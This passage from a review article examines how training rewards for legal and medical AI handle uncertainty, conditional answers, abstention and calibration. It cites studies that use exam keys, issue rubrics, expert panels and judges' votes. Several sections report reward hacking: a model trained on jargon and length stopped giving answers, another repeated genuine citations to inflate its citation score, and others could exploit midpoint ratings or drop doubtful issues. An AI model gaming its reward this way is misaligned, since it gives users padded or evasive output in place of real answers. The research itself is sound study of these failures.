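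Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, came closer to asking a model to admit doubt. Scher had GPT-4 Turbo classify the legal text in eight cases as ambiguous or unambiguous. The model's classifications differed from those of the federal appeals court for the western United States in half the cases. Eight cases are too few to measure how well a model recognizes ambiguity, and GPT-4 Turbo is old.

Training a model on court rulings with a reward that accepts only one answer pushes it toward naming the winning party every time. This could make its answers more stable without making it any better at expressing doubt. Such a model would pass a stability test even on a question that still divides judges. A better test would mix split decisions with unanimous ones and check whether the model expresses more doubt about the split ones.

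## Rewarding answers that depend on jurisdiction or missing facts

When an employee asks about a non-compete without naming a state, judges within each state may agree about the clause, because that state's rule can be quite clear. Most current rewards for legal models can't recognize a conditional answer such as "if you work in California, the clause is void".

### Exam keys, judgments and model judges

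The simplest legal rewards resemble the one behind AlphaMed. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal exams, using this reward:

reward = 0.9 × match with the key + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × legal validity

The first two parts of the reward are each scored 1 or 0. For the third, the validity score, another language model reads the reasoning and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. The highest possible reward is 1.2, and 0.9 of that comes from matching the answer key. The validity score also depends on how far the reasoning agrees with the keyed answer, so a well-argued reply that reaches a different answer can lose credit twice.

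In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters for Chinese law in five stages, each with its own reward.

| Stage | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recite a statute from its name or article number | Overlap with the real text |
| 2 | List every provision that applies to some facts | F1 score over the provisions |
| 3 | Answer a question with 16 options | 1 for the keyed option, 0 otherwise |
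| 4 | Predict a court's judgment | A second model compares the prediction with the real judgment |
| 5 | Draft a legal document | A rubric for that type of document |

The third stage uses 16 options, which makes lucky guesses rarer and so weakens the pressure against abstaining, although abstaining still earns nothing. With 16 options, at least one of seven blind guesses matches the answer key 36 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent with four options.

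In the fourth stage, a predicted prison term, fine or probation period earns a reward of 1 if it is within 10 percent of the real one. This tolerance is meant to allow for judges' discretion, but covers only a small part of that discretion. In one of the paper's examples, a couple recruited gamblers for a betting website, a crime that carries up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. If the court gave three years, only predictions between about 32 and 40 months would earn the reward, although many other sentences would be lawful.

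The five stages together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on Chinese bar exam questions from 56 to 62 percent. Li and colleagues didn't test the stages separately, so it's unclear which reward helped.

Other developers score responses without a reference answer. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to define three qualities of a good response: its style, its legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and its chain of reasoning. They scored responses on each quality and trained reward models to reproduce the resulting rankings. These reward models could give credit to a conditional answer because they don't compare it with a single correct one. However, one of the four legal elements is the final decision, and the style score measures how closely a response resembles real court documents. A court has to reach a decision, which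 a lawyer advising a client often can't do, so these reward models may still favor a definite conclusion.

### Scoring a judgment issue by issue

A more detailed reward breaks a judgment into the questions the court had to settle. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, had a language model do this for 24,406 Korean judgments to create the LEGIT dataset. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. The insurer owed the money only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Each requirement is a separate issue, and whether the accident was external depends on whether the person choked or had an existing medical condition.

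A response can earn up to 10 points:

score = 5 × (final order correct) + 2 × (share of issues raised) + 3 × (share of issues raised and decided as the court did)

The final order is either right or wrong. Two groups of Korean lawyers who applied the issue criteria to the same responses agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best language models agreed with the lawyers at up to 0.74. The models were more lenient than the lawyers, sometimes accepting a legal concept that only resembled the right one.

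Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, once with the full score as the reward and once with points for the final order alone. On 300 test cases, the average score was 4.02 before training, 4.31 after training on the final order and 4.77 after training on the full score. The model trained on the full score also got the final order right more often than the model rewarded only for the final order. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all predict the wrong order, while the issue scores can still distinguish better responses from worse ones.

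The trained model raised fewer of the relevant issues than it did before training, so this result doesn't show that rewarding coverage works. Its gains came from getting the final order and the individual issues right. The reward weights help explain the drop in coverage. In a case with ten issues, raising one more adds 0.2 points, and deciding it correctly adds another 0.3, while a wrong final order subtracts 5. Raising an issue and deciding it wrongly therefore lowers the expected score if it makes a wrong order more than 4 percentage points likelier. Lee and colleagues found that mistakes on smaller issues often go along with mistakes on the larger issues above them, so a model can score higher by leaving out the doubtful issues, even though a lawyer would want to hear about them.

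Giving the model relevant statutes and cases, without further training, raised its score by about 0.4 and improved all three parts, including the share of issues raised. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They trained each model only once, and scoring by issue took more than twice as long as scoring the final order.

The dataset also leaves out the most uncertain cases. Lee and colleagues removed criminal cases and any judgment that mentioned damages, shares of negligence or compensation for suffering, because judges have discretion over the amounts. Every remaining issue has one recorded conclusion. LEGIT can therefore reward a model for identifying what a result depends on, but it always fixes the facts and gives no credit for saying how different facts would change the result.

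### One question, two states

Suppose an employee asks, "My contract says I can't work for a competitor within 20 miles for six months after I leave. Is that enforceable?" For simplicity, assume the employee works in either Ohio or California. Ohio enforces such clauses if they are reasonable, while California voids them with narrow exceptions.

The table scores four replies in three ways. Exact match uses "yes" as the correct answer, in line with the general principles that bar exam candidates apply. The set reward accepts both "enforceable" and "void" and gives the F1 score of the results in the reply. The last column gives the F1 score over pairs of a condition and its result. This pair score is an illustration, and none of the legal training schemes described here uses it.

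| Reply | Exact match | Set reward | Condition-and-result pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "It depends." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "In Ohio, it is enforceable if the limits are reasonable and protect a legitimate interest." | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The Ohio rule, plus "In California, it is void unless an exception applies, such as the sale of a business." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Exact-match grading gives the highest reward to the least useful correct reply. The fourth reply's explanation would add nothing to its reward even if the reply ended in "yes", just as an explanation adds nothing on a medical exam question when only the boxed letter is graded.

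The set reward ranks the fourth reply first, but it doesn't check whether each result is matched to the right state. "It could be enforceable or void" would earn 1, and so would a reply that said the clause was void in Ohio and enforceable in California. Both would earn 0 under the reward for pairs. A bare "it depends" earns nothing under any of the three rewards, so training can reward conditional answers without rewarding empty hedges.

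The pair reward also sets a threshold for including a rule that the model isn't sure of. A model that knows Ohio's rule and states only that earns 0.67. If it adds a California rule that has a chance *p* of being right, it earns 1 when the rule is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, or 0.5 + 0.5*p* on average. Adding the rule therefore raises the average reward when *p* is above one third. That threshold is low for legal advice, and a developer could raise it by subtracting points for wrong rules.

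If the list included all 50 states, the fourth reply would earn only 2 × 2 / (2 + 50), or 0.08, and the highest-scoring reply would be a survey of the whole country, which few employees want to read. A developer could group the states by type of rule, such as bans, earnings thresholds and tests of reasonableness, or give more weight to the states where the person is most likely to work.

A reply that asks which state it is scores 0 in all three columns, because each column scores a single reply. To reward the question, a developer would have to continue the conversation with a simulated client who supplies the state, then score the final answer. The simulated patients in *MedAction* supply test results in much the same way. Each question would then need a small penalty, or the model might ask about everything.

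Checking the pairs is also harder than checking an answer letter. Someone has to write the list, and a judge has to decide whether "reasonable limits" and "no broader than the employer needs" state the same condition. The models that graded the Korean cases were lenient, which suggests that such a judge would sometimes accept a condition that was close but wrong.

### Facts missing from a benefits claim

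Officials who decide unemployment claims regularly can't decide yet. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them its training materials for these officials. The team wrote 250 questions and withheld one to four essential facts from 56 percent of them. In a typical claim, a worker quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The worker's eligibility depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it.

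The researchers gave four AI systems the relevant statutes and official guidance. They then tried more detailed instructions telling the systems to answer "inconclusive" when essential facts were missing. Their own method, SPEC, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate steps. One step lists what the law requires, another checks each requirement against the facts, and a third reviews both and decides whether anything essential is missing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

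| System | Complete cases | Cases with missing facts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 48 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 54 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90 | 44 | 64 |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68 | 90 | 80 |
| SPEC checklist | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The four systems averaged only 15 percent on cases with missing facts. Answering "inconclusive" every time would have scored 56 percent overall, more than any of them scored with the basic prompt. Their errors could also cause harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

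Some of this failure comes from the prompt, because the basic instructions asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case might be inconclusive. Detailed instructions helped a great deal, but they also made GPT 5.2 withhold decisions in cases that had all the necessary facts. The checklist avoided this trade-off. Merging its steps into one lowered accuracy on incomplete cases from 89 to 75 percent.

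SPEC changes how a model works through a case, not how it is trained, so the study doesn't test a reward. It does suggest that a reward could depend on whether the reply names the requirement that the facts leave open. The 89 percent figure measures only how often SPEC answered "inconclusive" when it should have, not how often it named the right missing fact.

The task was also unusually well suited to a checklist, because Colorado's guide lists the facts that each kind of claim requires. An employee's question about a non-compete comes with no such list. Afane and colleagues add that real claims are messier than theirs, with conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed.

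### When the sources don't contain the answer

A legal assistant can also lack the relevant law. Many systems search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which may answer even if the passages don't cover the question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a refusal in that situation.

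One study used 100 expert questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with several sets of passages, some that included the passage with the answer and others that left it out. Four language models replied to every version, and another model labeled the replies. When the answer was missing, replies that abstained ranked above replies that attempted an answer. When the answer was present, attempts ranked higher, and remaining ties were broken by whether the passages supported the reply, then by whether it was correct, and finally by whether it was complete.

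Of the criteria in these schemes, completeness comes closest to rewarding "it depends". A complete reply includes the rule, condition, exception or qualification needed to justify its conclusion. In one example, the question is whether a court must excuse jurors who have seen pretrial publicity about the case. A plain "No" ranks below a reply that adds that the judge can usually deal with any prejudice by instructing the jury. But completeness decides the ranking only when two replies are otherwise equal.

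When the passages don't contain the answer, the ranking depends only on whether the reply abstained. A bare refusal therefore ranks the same as one that explains which source is missing, although the second would be far more useful to a lawyer.

Training on these rankings improved the reward models' ability to pick the better of two replies by up to 25.6 percentage points. It also helped on US questions, with a gain of 16.2 points on a test about housing statutes, so some of the skill carried over to another legal system. The untrained models tended to favor short replies, and since refusals are usually shorter than answers, a reward model could score well on them just by preferring brevity. The largest gains came when the researchers balanced the lengths of the replies. The tests measure how well the reward models rank replies, not how a legal model trained with them would behave.

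### Several jurisdictions and changing law

Legal research is harder when a question covers more than one jurisdiction, even if the jurisdictions are specified. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with practicing lawyers on 200 US questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Scores on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average than on the others. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both sets of questions.

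Only one question asked for a survey of all 50 states. One product timed out, and another gave an incomplete summary based on a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited weak sources. If a reward required a rule for every state, models would have to produce something that lawyers struggle to document.

The comparison provides little evidence about how AI products handle missing facts, because the questions told participants which jurisdictions to search. One question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers identified the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals AI excluded the question from the scores, but the answers are slight evidence that the products could recognize a jurisdiction that didn't fit. The answers date from July 2025, so newer products may do better.

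A rule can also depend on the date. An Illinois worker who earns $78,000 is above the state's earnings threshold for a non-compete signed in December 2026 but below it for one signed in January 2027. A reward for conditional answers would have to include the date in the condition, and an answer key written in 2026 would soon reward answers based on outdated law.

Molfetta and colleagues built a test of this kind of change using European Union law. Their 1,127 multiple-choice questions ask what happens to one legal act when another repeals, corrects, completes or extends it, and draw on documents from 1953 to 2025. They also gave models reference texts with subtle alterations, such as a different effective date or a narrower scope, and the prompt allowed models to disregard a text that seemed misleading. Larger models were more likely to follow the false texts on legal questions. Verified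 sources reliably improved models' answers to medical questions.

A language model wrote the questions and the alterations, so some may be less realistic than a lawyer's. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any reward that uses a model to check legal conditions. If that model relies on an outdated statute, it would reward answers that state the old rule and mark the current rule as an error.

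### Rewards for sounding like a lawyer

Rewarding a model for appearing legally cautious can make it less useful than rewarding it for matching an answer key. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) demonstrated this in *Better Call Reward* by deliberately training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO to produce more citations, more legal jargon and longer replies. Correctness had no effect on the reward. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each reply with a line giving the answer.

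| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Sahoo and Shenk describe the trained model as noncommittal, but the length limit may explain most of the change. Replies were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 by the second half of training. Since the answer came last, a reply that hit the limit would often be cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say their experiment can't distinguish a learned reluctance to answer from this cutoff, and that testing the model with a higher limit would settle the question.

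The cutoff seems the more likely explanation, because nothing in the reward penalized an answer line. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward, but their proof assumes that adding the answer line doesn't change the score, so the reward by itself gives no reason to leave it out. Only about 35 replies gave an answer, too few for their accuracy to show much about whether the model kept its ability. The experiment also used only one model and one training run.

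The recommended changes are to put the answer first, limit the reward for length and include correctness in the reward. For a brief correct answer to compete with long essays, correctness would need a weight of more than about 2, compared with 1 for citations.

Even a reward for accurate legal content can go wrong. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its statute citations that were genuine, as well as for the legal task itself. The share rose from 54 to 93 percent, but the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. Citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5 because the model had learned to repeat genuine citations, which reduces the share of false ones without removing any. For example, a response with one genuine and one invented citation scores 50 percent, but citing the genuine one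 nine times raises the score to 90 percent.

Hu and colleagues limited the problem by switching off the citation reward once it stopped improving results on a separate set of cases, then returning to the best earlier version of the model. Citations then averaged 4.3 per response. A reward for condition-and-result pairs would have the same weakness if it counted every statement of a rule. A model could state Ohio's rule nine times to offset a wrong one for California, so the program would have to count each distinct pair only once.

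## Where a key for uncertain questions could come from

To score a stated probability, a ranked list or a conditional answer, a program must compare it with some record of what was right. Most of the training methods described so far reuse exam keys. Developers could instead use the votes of expert panels or of judges, including dissenting judges. They could also use later events, such as the result of an operation, or simulated patients whose odds the designers know.

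### Ten similar patients

Suppose ten patients arrive with the same findings, and surgery later shows that seven have appendicitis and three have a ruptured cyst. The findings support a 70 percent chance of appendicitis, but each patient's record contains one diagnosis, not that probability.

A model gives all ten patients the same probability *q* of appendicitis and is trained with the Brier score. When it is scored against the surgical diagnoses, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. An exam writer who turned these findings into a question would mark appendicitis as correct every time, or add a detail that rules out the cyst. The penalty would then be (1 − *q*)², which is lowest when *q* is 1.

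| Stated probability of appendicitis | Average penalty against surgical diagnoses | Average penalty against exam key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

A model trained with the same proper scoring rule learns 70 percent confidence from one set of labels and certainty from the exam key, because the key leaves out the three patients with cysts.

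Real outcomes alone wouldn't fix the single-key reward, because always naming appendicitis would still earn 0.7 on average, the highest possible. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that does work with single outcomes. The model picks a diagnosis at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the diagnosis is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that diagnosis. If it gives appendicitis 90 percent and the cyst 10 percent, naming appendicitis earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and naming the cyst earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Training therefore moves probability to the cyst until the split is 70 to 30.

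In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment with invented questions, a model also learned accurate probabilities from single outcomes, as long as the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation. The model saw one random yes-or-no answer per question and never saw a true rate.

Majority votes damage calibration in the same way as exam keys. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with three groups of cases. In the middle group, 70 percent of the true labels belonged to one class and 30 percent to another, but they gave every case the majority label. They then used temperature scaling to adjust a small network's confidence, which lowered its expected calibration error from 3.3 to 1.1 points against the majority labels but raised it from 6.3 to 9.6 points against the true ones. On four image and language benchmarks,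 using one randomly chosen annotator's label per case worked as well as using the full distribution of labels. The annotators for the two medical benchmarks were simulated.

The possible sources record different kinds of uncertainty.

| Source | Uncertainty it records | Cost | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | What incomplete findings leave open | Low where records exist, but the answer comes late | Doctors' decisions affect which events happen and which get recorded |
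| Expert panels | Disagreement among professionals | About 15 to 20 experts per question | The whole panel can be wrong |
| Judges' votes | Disagreement about the law or its application | Low, because many courts publish them | Most recorded votes are unanimous |
| Simulated patients | Chances set by the simulator | Low once the simulator exists | Real patients may differ |

### Later events as the key

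Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, made an answer key from hospital notes. They took 702 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, and split the notes from each at a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the earlier notes and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would receive a blood transfusion. In a separate step, the model answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions, and the answer to a quarter of them was "yes".

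The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with GRPO and a logarithmic score, then tested it on 500 questions about other patients.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 24.8% forecast for every question | 0.200 | not reported | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
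| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.80 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than that of a forecaster who gave every patient the average rate. After training, the model was well calibrated, even though Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO causes overconfidence. Choosing the final version of the model by its results on separate questions may have helped.

Many of these questions are about what doctors did rather than what was wrong with the patient. A patient may receive a transfusion because of severe bleeding or because the hospital gives transfusions readily, and a model trained on the outcome learns both influences. Treatment can also hide a risk. If doctors see a patient getting worse and prevent a breathing crisis, the label for "Will the patient need a ventilator?" is "no", even though the danger was real.

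A key built from confirmed diagnoses has a similar gap. Surgery can settle the diagnosis only for patients who have surgery, so the key leaves out those who go home and recover. A discharge diagnosis covers more patients, but it may be only a doctor's best judgment. Physicians can also disagree in hindsight. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, pairs of physicians reviewing the same emergency records agreed in 77 to 93 percent of cases.

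A single outcome can also reward bad reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may learn to rationalize whatever happened. For three of the ten patients, training rewards the model for arguing confidently for a cyst, even though the findings pointed to appendicitis. Those rewards balance out only over many similar patients.

In law, the nearest equivalent is whether a higher court reversed a ruling. The losing party decides whether to appeal, so many rulings never get this label. Appeals courts also often defer to the trial judge on the facts, so an upheld ruling may not be the only reasonable one.

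### The script concordance test

Medical educators have a test, the script concordance test, for situations in which experts may reasonably disagree. It measures how closely an examinee's use of new information matches that of experienced clinicians. In the theory behind the test, a script is a clinician's organized knowledge of an illness, its typical findings and its treatment. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin explain in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008) that each case must allow at least two reasonable diagnoses or plans. For each question, the examinee is given one of them and a new finding, and judges how the finding strengthens or weakens support for it.

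Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give the example of a 63-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with weakness on her left side.

| If you were thinking of | And then you find | Your hypothesis becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain abscess | She had dental work a month ago | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |
| Stroke | She uses a vaginal estrogen cream daily | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |
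| Brain metastasis | A CT scan without contrast is normal | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |

A rating of −2 means the finding rules out or nearly rules out the hypothesis, −1 means it makes the hypothesis less likely, and 0 means it changes nothing. A rating of +1 means the finding makes the hypothesis more likely, and +2 means it makes the hypothesis certain or almost certain. Examinees consider each finding separately.

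Each panel member takes the test alone, and their answers become the key. An answer's credit is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In an example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 panelists choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee then earns 1 for −2, 2/15 (0.13) for −1, 1/15 (0.07) for 0, and nothing for the other two ratings. Fournier and colleagues advise a panel of 15 to 20 for important exams.

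Writers of multiple-choice exams consider a question poor if experts disagree on the answer. In a script concordance test, questions with some expert disagreement are better at distinguishing experienced from inexperienced examinees, although Fournier and colleagues regard very wide disagreement as noise.

These credits would preserve less uncertainty than they seem to if they were used directly as a training reward. Suppose seven of ten panelists choose +1 and three choose 0. Answering +1 earns 1 and answering 0 earns 0.43, so a model does best by always answering +1. Partial credit only reduces the penalty for the less popular answer. To learn the 70 to 30 split, a model would have to state a probability for each rating and be scored with a proper scoring rule against the answer of a randomly chosen panelist.

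Even that probability reflects doctors' opinions rather than how often patients have the disease. If ten doctors each had to name the most likely diagnosis for the ten similar patients, all of them might say appendicitis, even though three of the patients had a cyst.

### How language models did on the test

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the questions came from ten international collections, nine of them newly released, and covered several specialties. The researchers compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training).

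| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also did much worse on these exams than they usually do on multiple-choice medical tests.

McCoy and colleagues reported "striking overconfidence, disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts". Models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often and "underused the 0 response" (quoted in Pittman, *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*). They tended to find significance in details that experienced doctors would ignore. According to the University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), some recent improvements to AI reasoning have made the overconfidence worse.

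The scores support only part of that explanation. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. This surprised the researchers in an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, because o1-preview usually did better on other medical tests. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score. The models differ in many ways besides their training on keyed answers, and all the ones in the table date from 2024 or 2025. An extreme rating also differs from a high stated confidence, though both can mislead a doctor about how much a finding matters.

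### Safe middle answers and mistaken panels

Script concordance scoring favors cautious ratings. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalyzed an earlier test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013) and found that an examinee who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees. That test had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the calculation for three tests with at least 15 panelists each.

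| Test | Always answering 0 | Random guessing | Students' average | Residents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | none took it | 68.1 |

On the radiation oncology test, answering 0 to every question would have scored slightly higher than the average student. Gemini scored 52.1 percent on the benchmark, about what this strategy would have scored on the radiation oncology test, though the benchmark used different questions. Some of the models' low scores may therefore come from a format that gives extreme ratings less credit on average.

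Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees exploited the midpoint answer, 0. A model trained on these credits probably would, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns points. Lubarsky and colleagues suggest limiting the number of questions for which 0 is the panel's favorite answer. In the radiation oncology test, keeping such questions below 7 percent put the score for always answering 0 two standard deviations below the average examinee's. But this limit would remove most of the questions that test whether someone can recognize an irrelevant finding, the skill that the models lacked.

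In *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) expects examinees to respond to such a limit by avoiding 0. He also doubts that 0 is often correct, because a finding that has nothing to do with a stroke might still make a brain tumor less likely, and so make a stroke more likely if the patient must have one or the other.

Custers's main objection is that the test treats popular opinion as truth. Panelists don't have to explain their answers, and an examinee who agrees with the minority loses credit without learning why. When surgeons believed that appendicitis always needed a prompt operation, a panel would have given little or no credit for considering antibiotics. A model trained with a proper score against the same panel would have learned to report that mistaken consensus accurately. Custers would use the test for teaching but not for exams that count.

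### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Developers often pay several experts and then discard their disagreement. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes using the majority vote of dermatologists, with the most experienced one breaking ties. *ER-Reason* (2025) has script concordance questions drawn from real emergency notes, but when two physicians differed, a third resolved the difference, leaving one consensus score.

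Other work keeps the individual opinions. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022) compares merging experts' outlines on medical images into one, averaging them, and training on each expert's outline separately. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of annotators' labels, because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. But in *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative* (2018), removing annotators' disagreement about skin lesions gave the best results, although the disagreement did predict the diagnosis better than chance.

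*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) trains a small model by reinforcement learning against the recorded discussion and conclusion of a tumor board, a meeting of cancer specialists about a patient. Unlike a vote count, the discussion can contain the reasons for a minority view, although the record still ends with one conclusion.

Replacing the experts with language models would be cheaper. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT wrote a 32-question script concordance test for students, and six models acted as the panel. But a model's repeated answers vary too little. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports that 24 pathologists reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions, while repeated answers from every model tested agreed on more, in one case on all 180. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.

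Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make each clinical decision ten times. Eleven of them gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Disagreement among physicians was typically about equal to a 72 to 28 split. The cases where a model's answers varied had almost no relation to those where physicians disagreed, so sampling a model repeatedly can't replace a panel of physicians.

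### Judges' votes

Courts record disagreement among judges at no extra cost to developers. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights in about 11,000 cases. Because a case can involve several alleged violations, the collection covers 17,604 separate decisions. Unlike the 500 divided US appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, it includes unanimous decisions, so it can test whether a model can tell divided decisions from unanimous ones.

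Only about 7 percent of the decisions were divided. In the court's seven-judge chambers, about 60 percent of the divided votes had a single dissenter. A model that predicted a unanimous vote every time would be correct about 93 percent of the time, and training on all the votes would give it little practice at expressing uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues tested models that predict the court's decisions. The models' confidence matched their accuracy acceptably but matched the split among the judges poorly. A developer who checked only whether the models predicted the majority would have missed the mismatch with the judges' split.

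The votes also have legal and political causes that a summary of the facts may not show. Xu and colleagues attribute the split votes mainly to the social and political context of the cases, and note that the human rights convention uses flexible wording so that judges can adapt it to different countries. The court's staff usually write the summaries, and their choice of words can favor one reading before the model sees the case.

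### Cases with odds set in advance

A simulator can provide the correct probability for an individual patient, which neither an outcome nor a panel does. Researchers can check a 70 percent forecast for a real patient only by grouping it with similar forecasts, but with DDXPlus they can compare it with the probability that the system calculated from that patient's symptoms. They can also draw a diagnosis at random from those probabilities and train a model on it, as Bereket and Leskovec did with their invented questions.

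Designers can also make questions unanswerable by removing information. For legal questions, Franzone and colleagues removed the passage with the answer and every other passage from the same part of the source. Nothing left in the documents could supply the answer indirectly, so declining to answer was correct by design. Their method turned 100 expert questions into 1,220 pairs of better and worse replies. Deleting facts from a patient's case is less reliable. In the study by Machcha and colleagues, human reviewers thought declining to answer was right for only 78 percent of the altered questions they labeled.

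The odds in a simulation are correct only for the simulated population. DDXPlus raises the rates of very rare diseases, so a model that learned those rates perfectly would overestimate how likely the diseases are in a clinic.

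## Whether doctors and lawyers decide better with lists and stated doubt

Rewarding AI for listing possible answers and stating its confidence honestly only makes sense if the lists and confidence levels help the reader. A doctor who sees three diagnoses, or "appendicitis, 50 percent", would need to make better decisions than one who sees only "appendicitis". Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on doctors and members of the public.

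### Two earlier experiments

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians from a group of 20 read each case and wrote a differential diagnosis without help. One then revised the list using search engines and medical references, and the other could also use AMIE.

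| Who wrote the list | Correct diagnosis in first ten | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, before any help | 34% | 16% |
| Clinicians with search | 44% | 24% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 52% | 25% |
| AMIE alone | 59% | 29% |

In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 in the search group. These counts imply that the AMIE group started about five percentage points lower, so its final lead of seven points understates how much the model helped. A model can add a diagnosis that a doctor has missed, but this one was hardly better than search at getting the correct diagnosis ranked first.

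An older experiment found that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge from short case descriptions what had caused patients' respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held, using AI would lower overall accuracy once more than about one case in five came from the biased model. Adding image-based explanations reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

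### One diagnosis, five, or the reasoning behind one

The most direct comparison of a single answer with a list is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30, and each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats, and the fourth had no AI help. The table compares each of the first three groups with the fourth.

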